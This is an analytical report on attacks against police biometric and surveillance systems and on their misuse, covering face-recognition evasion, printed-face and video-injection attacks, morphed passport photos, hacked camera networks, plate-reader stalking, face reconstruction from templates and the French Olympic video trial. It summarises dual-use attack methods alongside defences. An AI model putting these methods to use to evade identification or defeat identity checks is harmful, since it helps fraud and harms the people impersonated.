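The railway trial cost more than £320,000 and produced one alert, which was false. Western Australia used the same NEC software and got 209 alerts, so the product alone can't explain the result. Perhaps no wanted people passed the cameras, or the system missed those who did, or they saw the signs and went another way. The figures don't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many wanted people were in the stations.

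A correct alert does not always lead to an arrest either. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* points out that most of the people flagged in the Met's report were not wanted for arrest. Reuters watched officers in Victoria stop one man who was on the list because of court-imposed restrictions, and they let him go after a few questions.

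The Met told Reuters that no false alert had ever led to an arrest, but a stop can do harm even without an arrest. The system wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, a community worker. The South East Londoner reported that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. He and Big Brother Watch challenged the Met in the High Court, which ruled in April 2026 that the force's use of the technology was lawful.

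### Ways to deceive the software

The British Transport Police have promised to announce deployments in advance, put up signs and offer alternative routes to people who would rather not be scanned. These measures deliberately favour the public, but they also let wanted people avoid the cameras. A force relying on such cameras will therefore mostly catch people who are careless, unaware or in a hurry.

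The Metropolitan Police's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using Live Facial Recognition* describes a robbery suspect whom the Met's live facial recognition picked out in Stratford in April 2025. He tried to deceive the police rather than the camera by producing a false passport, but officers compared him with earlier custody pictures and arrested him. Cases like this come only from people whom the camera found, so they can't show how often a disguise works.

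People can evade facial recognition by changing their face or clothing, without any calculation. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) came up with 120 ways to do this and tested 50 in the laboratory, of which 19 succeeded. They made seven disguises from those 19 and first tried them on 14 white participants. That sample is small and uniform, but the number of workable ideas fits the phishing study's finding that attackers can do a lot without gradients.

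The printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition date from 2016, and the models they misled are long out of date. In a separate study, glasses with patterns made by generative networks caused up to 81 percent of the video frames in a clip to be classified as someone else. When the aim was to pass as a particular person, the average was about 68 percent. These results show that a worn pattern can mislead a model, but they don't establish that one would work against today's police cameras.

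Impersonation is harder than evasion because the attacker has to look like one chosen person, not just unlike himself. The easiest method is to show the camera that person's picture. In *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) studied shirts with printed faces, which border authorities had already identified as a possible tool. The Darmstadt group used 100 shirts with computer-generated faces. Eight people wore them in front of a plain white wall, and the researchers recorded 1,608 attacks in eight poses and conditions.

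Three face detection programs found the face printed on the shirt more than 99 percent of the time. They usually found the wearer's real face too, unless he covered it with his hands. In the group's earlier paper, *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022), two recognition systems accepted about 99 percent of attempts when the real face was hidden and the shirt carried the same picture as the identity document. Those conditions favoured the attacker, and a border guard would probably wonder why a traveller was covering his face.

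The researchers then tested a defence that checks where the face is in relation to the body and treats a face at chest height as suspicious. On their own images, this separated attacks from genuine attempts perfectly, whereas the best of five earlier methods had an error rate of about 12.5 percent. However, they chose the best threshold using the same images, which all had the same white background. The method also assumes that only one person is in view. That is reasonable at an automated border gate, but in a crowd, the face of a short person standing in front of a tall one could be mistaken for a face printed on a shirt.

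Ibsen and colleagues note that recognition systems which did better on genuine faces also tended to be more vulnerable to such tricks, accepting more photographs and replayed videos. This makes sense, because software that recognises a man well in poor light will also recognise a good picture of him.

### Moore's test and the video feed

An injection attack bypasses the camera. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET and a former member of a British police cybercrime unit, demonstrated one at London's Waterloo station. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026*, he approached the station's security staff about a controlled test, apparently got their agreement, and had himself added to a watchlist. He then walked through the station while face-swapping software made him look like Tom Cruise in the live feed.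 The recognition system, which used Corsight's software, did not flag him.

Moore presented the test at a security conference in 2026, but Tech Show London (2025) had already advertised it for a talk in March 2025. Accounts differ on what the guards would have seen. Biometric Update reported that the pictures looked normal to human operators, while WeLiveSecurity, ESET's own news site, wrote that anyone looking for Moore would have seen the actor Tom Cruise. If the pictures did show Cruise, a guard might notice that something was wrong.

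The test shows that the matching software had no effective check on whether its video was real. Moore had the operators' cooperation and could alter the feed, so the test doesn't show that a passer-by could do the same. An intruder with that access could also switch the system off or delete his own name from the watchlist. Altering the video would mainly help someone who wanted the system to appear to be working, such as an intelligence service protecting an officer over several months. ESET, which sells security products, benefits from public concern about such weaknesses, though this doesn't make the result wrong.

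Moore's other test is more worrying for governments that check identities online. He made a false identity document, injected artificial video into a bank's face check and opened an account, which he then closed and reported to the bank. Customers supply the camera in a remote check, so he didn't have to break into one belonging to the bank. People who apply for benefits from home also use their own cameras.

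Attackers can target the stored picture that the software compares a face with by submitting a morphed photograph, which blends two people's faces so that the software may accept either of them. If a passport office accepts a morphed photograph from an accomplice with a clean record, it issues a genuine passport that a fugitive can use. The forger has to control the photograph submitted with the application, so an office that takes its own pictures removes most of the opportunity.

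| Attack | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Evading a street camera | His own face and clothing |
| Showing a picture at a gate | The target's picture, often his document, and little supervision |
| Injecting video at a station | The cable or the software, usually with an insider's help |
| Injecting video in a remote check | His own phone or computer |
| Morphing a document photograph | The picture that the issuing office accepts |

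### Defences built for a person who wants to be recognised

Most defences against false faces come from identity checks. The international standard for testing them, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines a presentation attack broadly, as a presentation made "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". This includes hiding one's own face as well as wearing a likeness of someone else's. In practice, a liveness check (a test of whether a living person is in front of the camera) relies on someone who stands still and follows instructions because he wants to be let in. It may ask him to blink or turn his head. Moore argues that such simple requests no longer offer meaningful protection, and a police camera can't make them anyway. Pedestrians don't know when the system is examining them, and a fugitive who did know would not cooperate.

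When a passport gate can't confirm that a face is real, it stays shut and a guard comes over, but a street camera that only rejects a face as false lets a fugitive walk on. To stop him, an operator would have to treat every rejection as an alert, which in a winter crowd would mean stopping many people because they are wearing scarves.

Thresholds create a similar conflict. In one experiment that Ibsen and colleagues cite, custom silicone masks fooled a commercial system in up to 28 percent of attempts when it allowed one false acceptance in 1,000, but stopped working when it allowed only one in 10,000. A stricter threshold therefore protects a passport gate from impostors, but it makes evasion easier on the street, where a disguise only has to lower the wearer's score below the threshold. In the Corsight test, raising the threshold from 45 to 63 increased the share of listed people whom the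 system missed from about 6 to 17 percent, and those people weren't trying to avoid it.

Software certified to resist masks and photographs protects a police force mainly against impersonation. The certificate is little help in estimating how many wanted people will get past a camera by wearing a hat.

### Wrongful arrests in Jacksonville

In November 2023 a man approached a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A month later, a facial recognition search of grainy security video returned Robert Dillon as a possible match. He lived more than 300 miles away and, according to his lawsuit, had never been to the town. Police arrested him the following August, and prosecutors later dropped the case. His complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, accuses the investigating officer of treating a list of possible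 matches as a near-certain identification and of omitting evidence in Dillon's favour from the warrant application. A court has yet to rule on these claims.

Jalil Richardson spent nearly three months in jail over a stolen car sold outside a Jacksonville supermarket in April 2025. His wife told reporters officers had described him as an "85 percent match", according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom, home, job*. Timecards showed he had been at work in North Carolina, almost 400 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, after the family had lost their home.

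The buyer of the car had also picked Richardson out of a photo line-up, but this did not independently confirm the software's match, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued in Dillon's case. Face recognition software selects people because they resemble the person in the video, so an innocent man it selects is likely to resemble the culprit. The other people in the line-up are chosen because they resemble the suspect, not the culprit, so a witness who honestly picks the closest face may repeat the software's mistake. If police suspected an innocent man for some other reason, he would have no such resemblance to the culprit, and a witness's choice would be stronger evidence.

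The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denied that facial recognition was the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest. Sheriff T.K. Waters said in 2025 that he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a match as probable cause, the legal basis for an arrest. Yet Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) found that the line-up was the only other investigative technique anyone had identified. A rule that a match is only a lead does little if police can justify an arrest with a line-up built around that match.

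Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, links a third Jacksonville case to faulty use of facial recognition and a lack of investigative rigour. An innocent 38-year-old father was arrested. The case cost him $45,000, and a court temporarily separated him from his daughter. A judge ordered the case expunged, but a police report that should have been removed remained.

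The ACLU has counted at least 15 people in the United States arrested since 2019 because of wrong facial recognition matches. The true number is probably higher, because a defendant may never learn that police used a face search. Nobody has published a reliable count of the searches, so no one can calculate an error rate from these cases.

### Searches of old pictures in Britain

A very large database makes false matches hard to avoid. Suppose, again for illustration, that a search compares one picture with 19 million others at a false match rate of 1 in 100 million. If the culprit isn't in the database, the chance of at least one false match is about 17 percent. At a rate of 1 in a million, a false match is almost certain. Crime scene pictures are also often worse than mugshots, so the real rate for a blurred image may be higher.

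National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the German company Cognitec's software, which searches the Police National Database. Quinn, in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, reports that at one of the lower settings the false positive rate was 0.04 percent for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The Home Office was running version 5.5 when Cognitec was already selling 5.9, which the company said was more accurate and much less biased. The Home Office has since bought a replacement from another supplier.

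Police had a reason to prefer a lower setting. Wilding and Boffey found that forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. A longer list gives investigators more to work with, but it harms the innocent people on it.

How much harm this does depends on what investigators check. British forces make more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Government inspectors found that investigators didn't always corroborate a match before acting on it. A match doesn't meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports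 that the data protection regulator's audit of the Met found more serious problems in retrospective search than in live search, and that all three of its urgent recommendations concerned retrospective search. Searches of old pictures seem more dangerous at present than live cameras, which attract most of the protest.

### The five exposure questions

| Question | Identity check | Live watchlist | Retrospective search |
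|---|---|---|---|
| Who can put inputs before the system? | The person claiming an identity, who may own the camera | Everyone who passes | Anyone who appears in a crime picture or supplies one |
| What does an attacker gain? | Another person's passage, money or benefits | Freedom from arrest | Suspicion falls on somebody else, or on nobody |
| How many units fail together? | All gates with the same software | All cameras with the same software or watchlist | All forces that search the same database |
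| How fast does an error become action? | Seconds | Minutes, after an officer looks | Days to months |
| Would anyone notice? | Perhaps the person impersonated, later | A false stop, yes; a missed face, no | The wrong suspect, once police question him |

Shared databases and software spread mistakes as well as attacks. Every force that searched the Police National Database used the same Cognitec software, so its bias affected them all. The National Physical Laboratory found the problem in 2024, but the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of it only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. If officials can take that long to disclose a known fault, an attack that someone had tried to hide could last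 longer.

The police lead for facial recognition told LBC that forces should share data on the most serious offenders, and that a camera outside a football match should check for wanted people from the visiting team's city. The proposed national watchlist would probably help police catch more of them, but it would also add false alerts in proportion to the number of names, and one corrupted entry could reach every force that used the list.

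How quickly police act on a match is a poor guide to the harm it can cause. A live alert gives an officer a minute or two, but the person is present and can show a document, although this did little to help Thompson. In Dillon's case, about eight months passed between the match and the arrest, long enough to establish where he had been on the night in question.

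## Camera networks and biometric databases as targets

A foreign intelligence service, a drug cartel or an officer spying on a former girlfriend wants a police camera to work, unlike a fugitive, and the better it recognises people, the more useful it is to them. They don't need masks or printed faces, so a liveness check does not stop them. No intruder in the cases below is known to have needed to fool a model, so their methods fall largely outside the NIST taxonomy.

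### The parts of a camera network

In a typical city network, cameras send video over cables or mobile links to a control room or data centre, where servers store it. Search software reads licence plates, compares faces or picks out objects. Officers log in to watch live video or search the archive, and equipment suppliers often keep remote access to update and repair their systems.

An intruder's access depends on the point of entry. A single camera gives one view, the central servers give the view from every camera that feeds them, and the archive adds past footage. A stolen user account may be the most useful way in, because it comes with the search software and the intruder doesn't have to copy or analyse any video. A supplier's access could open the networks of many cities at once.

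The cameras are usually the easiest part to attack because there are so many of them. In 2019, security engineer Paul Marrapese found that he could break into millions of them from his home office, according to Associated Press' *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent. Israel hacked it*. A scan in 2026 found nearly 3 million unprotected feeds, including nearly 2,000 in Iran. Israel's National Cyber Directorate, cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*, lists the common weaknesses as weak passwords, outdated software and direct exposure to the internet. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that some of the flaws used in recent attacks had been fixable since 2017.

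Many internet-connected cameras belong to shops and households, so these counts don't measure how well governments protect their own cameras. But private cameras can film things a government wants to hide. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, a poultry farmer in northern Israel noticed that the language setting on the camera above his chicken coop had changed to Arabic. Hackers had broken into the camera, which had a view of Israeli security activity near the Lebanese border. The directorate helped him secure it and point it somewhere else.

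### What automated search adds

The amount of surveillance video once protected the people in it. Ten thousand cameras record 240,000 hours a day, and watching all of it at normal speed would take 30,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told the Associated Press that hackers could always get into cameras, but that humans then had to do the work of finding the person the hackers wanted.

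Older software could recognise faces or number plates but offered only a few dozen preset searches. Srivastava and Miller (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي.. مخاوف استغلال كاميرات المراقبة المرورية للتجسس*, a Financial Times report published in Arabic by Al Bayan, describe tools that accept searches in ordinary language. An intelligence officer can ask for two men handing over a bag, someone who changes clothes several times a day, or a car that keeps passing the same place. The earliest working version the newspaper found dates from about 2023. Once such a system has identified someone, it can quickly piece together months of that person's movements and trace their contacts. Old footage is therefore valuable even to an intruder who had no suspect in mind when it was recorded.

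Srivastava and Miller's sources said that Iran had hacked cameras in Israel but gained little, because it couldn't analyse the constant flow of images. That limit may apply to finding people in a city, but other uses, such as checking whether a missile hit the right building, need only one camera and one person watching. Yossi Karadi, head of the Israeli directorate, said that Iranian operatives had accessed a street camera overlooking the Weizmann Institute of Science shortly before a ballistic missile hit it in June 2025. Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, assesses that Iran uses hacked cameras to support missile operations and check the damage afterwards.

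### The Tehran cameras

Iran installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to successive waves of protest. In the metro, facial recognition picks out women who aren't wearing the compulsory headscarf. Sanctions made the equipment harder to protect against hacking, because Iran often had to rely on Chinese electronics, older systems and pirated copies of Windows.

Iranian officials had plenty of warning that their surveillance cameras were vulnerable. In 2021 an exile group leaked footage of abuses in Tehran's Evin prison, and in 2022 another group said it had hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city. During the 12-day war of June 2025, Israel bombed a meeting of the Supreme National Security Council and injured President Masoud Pezeshkian. That September Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, told Iranian media that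 all the cameras at the country's intersections were "in the hands of Israel".

On 28 February 2026 Israel killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and several senior security officials as they met in Tehran. The Associated Press account of how cameras contributed to the killings combines public evidence with claims from two people not authorised to speak.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Hackers got into Iranian state cameras in 2021 and 2022 | Footage and data that the groups released; the figure of 5,000 cameras is one group's own |
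| Israel used cameras to find the June 2025 meeting | Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary |
| Israel used hacked cameras, with other intelligence, to find Khamenei | An anonymous intelligence official and an anonymous person briefed on the operation |
| At least one camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound | The same two people |
| Almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras had been sending data to servers in Israel for years | Only the person briefed on the operation |
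| Algorithms helped work out home addresses, routes to work and who guarded whom | Only the person briefed on the operation |

The Financial Times had earlier reported that the cameras were used, but the two news organisations' anonymous sources may be the same people. The Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to questions. Alexander Bortnikov, director of Russia's Federal Security Service, later said publicly that software flaws in Tehran's video surveillance had helped reveal the victims' location, but he may have been repeating the press reports.

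The evidence that outsiders had access to Tehran's cameras is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this access decided the outcome. Amit Assa, a former official of Israel's Shin Bet security service, told the Associated Press that such operations also depend on undercover agents and bugged conversations. He said cameras matter because they let officers confirm a person's identity before a strike.

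Iran kept expanding the network despite the known breaches. During the protests of December 2025, the government put up new cameras to watch the crowds, and one of Srivastava and Miller's sources said that Israel broke into those feeds in real time. Removing cameras would have made Iran's leaders safer from Israel, but they apparently considered the protesters a greater threat than Israeli surveillance.

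### Moscow's reported response

Khamenei's death alarmed the Russian security services. They shut down parts of a special surveillance system that protects Vladimir Putin and his closest aides, according to people who spoke anonymously to Srivastava and Miller. Unlike Bortnikov's warning, this account is not on the record. One of the sources said the system was separate from the roughly 300,000 cameras that monitor Moscow's residents, and that it was turned back on only after engineers had checked it thoroughly and tried to isolate it from the internet. Putin's spokesman did not reply to the newspaper.

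If the report is accurate, it's doubtful whether the engineers secured the right cameras. The camera that reportedly helped Israel in Tehran showed where people parked, and Moscow's ordinary street cameras can also film drivers' and bodyguards' cars. A freelance Ukrainian hacker told the Financial Times that hackers were still regularly breaking into cameras in Moscow, even around the Kremlin. He had a reason to boast, and he declined to say whether Ukraine could analyse the pictures on a large scale.

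### A cartel and the cameras of Mexico City

A drug cartel had used a city's cameras in a similar way by 2018, according to the US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025). While the FBI was working on the case against the drug lord known as El Chapo, someone connected to the cartel told an agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker watched people entering and leaving the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI assistant legal attaché. He used the attaché's phone number to obtain call records and location data, and used the city's cameras to follow the attaché and identify the people the attaché met. The cartel then intimidated potential sources and cooperating witnesses and killed some of them.

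This account is second-hand. The auditors were repeating what the FBI had told them, and part of it came from the cartel's associate. They wrote that the hacker "used" the camera system but did not explain how he got access, so he could have bribed an operator. Reuters' *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025) similarly corrects an earlier headline, which had claimed that the cartel hacked phones.

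The FBI could not have fixed this weakness, because the cameras belonged to a foreign city. The auditors instead criticised its training and its planning for "ubiquitous technical surveillance", the FBI's term for the combination of cameras, phone records, travel data and payments that can expose an agent. They found that a senior team set up in 2023 to identify the FBI's weaknesses had produced a list so general that it appeared to omit some the FBI's own counterintelligence division had already found.

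### Officers who track people they know

The best-documented misuse involves licence-plate readers, cameras that photograph passing vehicles and store each plate with a time and place. The American company Flock Safety runs a nationwide network of these cameras that police officers can search. An officer needs only a login and a plate number to track someone.

A Milwaukee officer allegedly searched for his girlfriend's license plate 124 times and her former partner's 55 times, entering "investigation" as the reason each time. According to Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner* (2026), one of the alleged victims discovered this on a website that publishes search logs released by police agencies. In Shively, Kentucky, police arrested an officer accused of searching 2,048 times for two vehicles registered to the mother of his child. He made 241 of those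 searches while she had a protection order against him, and he entered a drug investigation as the reason, according to KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system*.

The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) lists dozens of such cases. In Indianapolis, prosecutors charged an officer with using a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. San Jose fired an officer for allegedly tracking a domestic violence victim on behalf of her abuser. In that case, an outsider used the network through an officer and needed no technical skill. A cartel or a foreign service could recruit an officer in the same way.

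*The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) lists more than 200 incidents, including stalking, wrongful stops and other misconduct. Many of the entries are allegations, and the institute is a law firm that is suing cities over these networks. Nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from these cases without knowing how many officers have access and how many searches they make. How the stalking cases came to light is more informative than the total, because internal investigations first uncovered only a few of them and most emerged after a victim complained.

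### Rebuilding a face from a template

Theft from a face database raises a further problem because the people in it can't change their faces. Researchers can now turn many face templates, which are lists of numbers that look meaningless to a person, back into convincing portraits. Operators have sometimes treated templates as safer to store than pictures.

Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, assumed an attacker who has a stolen template and can put his own pictures through the same recognition model. He collects public photographs and calculates two templates for each, *e*′ from the target model and *e* from a model that an existing image generator understands. He then trains a small network *M* to translate one into the other by minimising the average error over *N* photographs:

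(1/*N*) Σ ‖*M*(*e*′ᵢ) − *e*ᵢ‖²

He then translates the stolen template and gives it to the generator, which produces a portrait. This last step took 2.6 seconds in the researchers' tests.

They tried the method on 1,000 pictures of people who weren't in the training data and submitted the resulting portraits to four other recognition models. On average, these models accepted 84 percent of the portraits made from one ordinary system's templates and 77 percent of those made from another's. Without the translation *M*, the averages were below 8 percent. When the original photographs were only 112 by 112 pixels, the average for the first system fell to 63 percent.

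These figures are high partly because the test was lenient. Each of the four models had a threshold that let through one impostor in 100, whereas a border gate may allow one in 1,000 or fewer. The figures also depend on which model checks the portraits, since one accepted 99 percent of those from the first system and another only 66 percent. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) also tests rebuilt faces on a different model from the one under attack, which is sensible because a picture could exploit one model's quirks without looking much like the person.

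An attacker who has stolen a set of face templates and has the software that produced them can identify people without reconstructing their faces. He can compute templates from photographs of people who interest him and look for matches in the stolen set. An intelligence service could use a stolen border database this way to learn which of its rivals' officers had crossed under false names.

Membership inference attacks test whether a record was in a model's training data. They normally can't show who is on a police watchlist, because the watchlist is a set of templates stored alongside a model that someone else has already trained. They would matter only if the police had trained the model on their own custody photographs.

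### Protecting and replacing templates

People can't replace their faces after a data breach the way they can replace a stolen card number. Template protection tries to solve this by storing a transformed version of the face template that depends on a secret. If the database leaks, the operator changes the secret and makes new templates, and the old ones no longer match. *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) argues that face-matching networks already allow this kind of replacement.

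Han and colleagues tested three protection schemes on templates from a model designed for privacy. The averages below are calculated from their results for the four judges.

| Protection | Average share of portraits accepted | Range across the four judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 percent | 67 to 98 percent |
| MLP-Hash | 66 percent | 55 to 82 percent |
| SlerpFace | 28 percent | 8 to 79 percent |
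| PolyProtect | 20 percent | 6 to 50 percent |

MLP-Hash is designed to give each user a separate secret, but the researchers used one secret for everyone. Its weak result is therefore better evidence about careless use than about the scheme as intended. They gave each person separate parameters for PolyProtect, which performed best.

Giving each person a separate secret works at a passport gate, where the traveller has said who he is and the system can look up his secret. In a watchlist search, the person hasn't been identified, so the system must either use the same secret for everybody or keep all the secrets accessible, where a thief who gets the templates may find them too. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025) tested PolyProtect with shared secrets and predicted that sharing them would make recognition less accurate. On a street camera, that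 would mean more missed faces or more false alerts.

An operator can also split each template between servers, but Han and colleagues found that 32.5 percent of portraits still fooled one model when less than 30 percent of the template had leaked. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer compare templates without decrypting them, takes a lot of computing time. The system must still reveal whether it accepts or rejects a match, and *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) describes an attack that uses only those decisions.

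These methods protect templates but not photographs. A thief who copied the custody pictures in Britain's Police National Database would not need to reconstruct faces from templates. Changing the secret afterwards would protect the recognition system, but the stolen pictures could still be used to identify the people in them.

### Defences against people who want the system to work

The designers of these systems focused on the people in front of the cameras, such as protesters in Tehran and car thieves in American towns. But the attackers in the cases above were foreign intelligence services, a cartel and the police themselves, so most of the useful defences do not involve making a model harder to deceive.

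Segmentation divides a network so that a hacker who breaks into one part, such as a roadside camera, can't reach the rest, such as the central archive. It may include cutting the network off from the internet. But officers want to search other forces' cameras and suppliers want to make repairs remotely, and each connection that allows this weakens the separation. The Associated Press notes that even a sealed network is vulnerable to one disloyal employee.

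Access logs are the main defence against that employee, provided somebody reads them. The police department in Katy, Texas, praised Flock's permanent record of who searched, when and why. Yet its case began with a complaint from an officer's ex-wife, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Former Katy police officer charged with stalking, misuse of official information*. The department now checks a random sample of officers every month and everyone with search rights every quarter. It has also restricted searching to officers with an investigative role, which may be the most useful change because it leaves fewer people to monitor.

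Flock has added software that looks for unusual searches, and it detected the Kentucky officer's searches, but only after there had been more than 2,000. The company has also begun to remove officers' names and the plates they searched for from the logs it shares, so the alleged victim in Milwaukee could no longer find the searches the same way. Publishing plate numbers could let a suspect check whether the police were looking for him. But reporters and victims found several cases that supervisors had missed, and publishing the numbers after a delay would have kept most of that benefit. Search logs can't reveal an intruder who copies video directly from a camera, because he never makes a search.

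Deleting records sooner limits how much a thief can take at once. Milwaukee's plate records remain searchable for up to 30 days, so keeping them for seven would remove about three quarters of the archive. In August 2026 Flock suggested seven days but left the decision to police departments, which the Institute for Justice (2026) dismissed as "window dressing". Shorter retention would not have helped Tehran, however, if Israel did copy the video continuously for years, and it does not stop an officer who searches every day from keeping his own record of where someone has been.

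### How exposed these systems are

The first exposure question is who can give the system inputs. For camera networks and biometric databases, it matters more who can get information out, so the table shows that instead.

| Question | Camera network | Licence-plate database | Face database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach it? | Hackers, operators and suppliers | Every officer with a login, and anyone who borrows one | Administrators, suppliers and intruders |
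| What does an attacker gain? | The movements of leaders, agents or troops | The movements of anyone who drives | Identities that people can't replace |
| How many units fail together? | All cameras that share a server, supplier or software flaw | Every force whose records the account can search | Everyone whose record is in the database |
| How fast does a breach become action? | Minutes with live video, months when building a pattern | Minutes if a camera has just seen the car | Days to years |
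| Would anyone notice? | Rarely, if the intruder only watches | Yes, if someone reads the logs | Perhaps only when the data appears elsewhere |

The owner of a camera network may learn of a breach only if the intruder wants it known. The groups that broke into Iranian cameras in 2021 and 2022 wanted publicity and released what they found. An intelligence service has good reason to hide its access and leave the cameras running normally.

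## Crowd monitoring and riot control

Police monitoring a demonstration or a stadium want to know how many people are there, whether part of the crowd is dangerously tight and whether something has gone wrong. Software can estimate this from ordinary street cameras and drones, and police often don't need anyone's name. Some people in the crowd want the software to fail, and a lawful protester in a mask looks much like a violent one.

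### How the systems work

A person detector draws a box around each person it finds in a picture and gives each box a confidence score. The system keeps only the boxes that score above a threshold. If an operator marks a forbidden area, the system can raise an alert when a box enters it. It can also follow a box from frame to frame to detect someone walking the wrong way.

Detectors struggle in a packed crowd, where people hide most of each other's bodies, so crowd counters often do without boxes. To make the training data, people put a dot on every head in a photograph, and engineers blur each dot into a small smudge whose values add up to one. A neural network then learns to produce this density map, *D*, from the photograph alone. In a new picture, the estimated number of people is the sum of the map over all pixels *p*:

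count = Σ *D*(*p*)

Dividing the count by the area of ground in view gives the average number of people per square metre. The count can be correct even if the software is wrong about where people are. If it mistakes a row of trees for 50 people and misses 50 people in a packed corner, the errors cancel, and anyone relying on the total won't see that the corner is dangerous.

Engineers can detect sudden movement with a simple rule, such as an alert when many people move faster than a set speed. They can also train a model on ordinary footage and have it flag whatever looks different. The second method needs no list of dangerous events, but it may flag a harmless event such as a marching band, which can differ from ordinary footage as much as a panic does.

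Police and armies use less-lethal weapons, such as tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, to drive people back without killing them. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that Israel had installed turrets at two places in the West Bank. Soldiers operated the turrets remotely and could fire both tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, while software tracked the targets. Detection errors matter more in aiming weapons than in counting crowds, because a sponge round that misses a moving leg can hit someone else in the eye.

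| System | Status |
|---|---|
| Person detection, crowd density and sudden movement | On trial in France until the end of 2030 |
| Drone observation | In use in London; the French trial also covers drone images |
| Behaviour detection in shops | Proposed in France, but Parliament left it out of a 2026 law |
| Remote less-lethal weapons that track targets | Installed in the West Bank by 2022 |

### The trial at the Paris Olympics

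A French law of May 2023 allowed algorithms to analyse video in real time at large sporting, recreational and cultural events, mainly with the 2024 Olympics in mind. The software looked for eight kinds of event and alerted a human operator, but did not identify anyone. The railway company SNCF had an obvious use for it, with about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them.

The law also set up an independent committee, the Comité d’évaluation, to judge the results. Its report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), covers the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP and the city of Cannes. The table gives an example result for each function.

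| Function | Example | Committee's view |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden area | SNCF: 660 correct alerts, 233 false | Broadly satisfactory |
| Moving in a forbidden direction | Paris police: 21 alerts, none false | Broadly satisfactory |
| Crowd density | RATP: 305 correct, 41 false | Broadly satisfactory |
| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police: 2 alerts, none false | Uncertain |
| Abandoned objects | RATP: 42 correct, 151 false | Uneven |
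| Firearms | Cannes: many false alerts | Uneven, but improved later |
| Fire | Paris police: 7 alerts, 3 false | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Paris police dropped it after early tests | Very unsatisfactory |

Abandoned objects were hard to detect because stations contain many other things that don't move. The software raised alerts for benches, puddles and cleaning buckets, and sometimes for homeless people sitting on the floor. Of SNCF's 270 alerts during the Olympics, 102 were technically correct, but 81 of those were for cleaning equipment. In Cannes, the firearm detector reacted to people stretching out an arm or scratching their nose, but missed guns that police officers carried close to the body, and the fall detector mistook a pavement for a person.

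Some of the better results depend a lot on the settings, because a detector that never raises an alert produces no false alarms. RATP set the speed threshold for a crowd movement so high that the software raised no such alert during the Olympics. Operators often set the density threshold at more than ten people at a density above five per square metre, which partly explains why the system found no overcrowding at the Cannes film festival.

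The committee could say little about what the software missed, because operators rarely checked. SNCF did review crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024 and found that none of the cameras set up to measure density could have captured it. The Paris police kept statistics for the Paralympics but not for the Olympics.

Even correct alerts seldom mattered much. RATP received 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics and passed 14 to its command post. The Paris police acted on 55 of their 431 alerts at the Paralympics, but the committee credits the software with only one police intervention in a situation that officers would otherwise have missed. In that case, someone had entered a large area without permanent patrols on an uninhabited island at Vaires-sur-Marne.

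The committee called the system's usefulness "limited but real" and pointed out that the Games had an exceptional number of police, who would have noticed most things anyway. This reasonably explains the low number of interventions, but it doesn't support using the software at other heavily policed events, which include most big demonstrations.

### What French law has allowed since

The original permission ended in March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it in a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it was unrelated to the rest of the bill. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group, has since cited that ruling in another case. A later law continued the trial until the end of 2027. In 2026 the RIPOST law, a package of public order measures, moved the end date to 31 December 2030.

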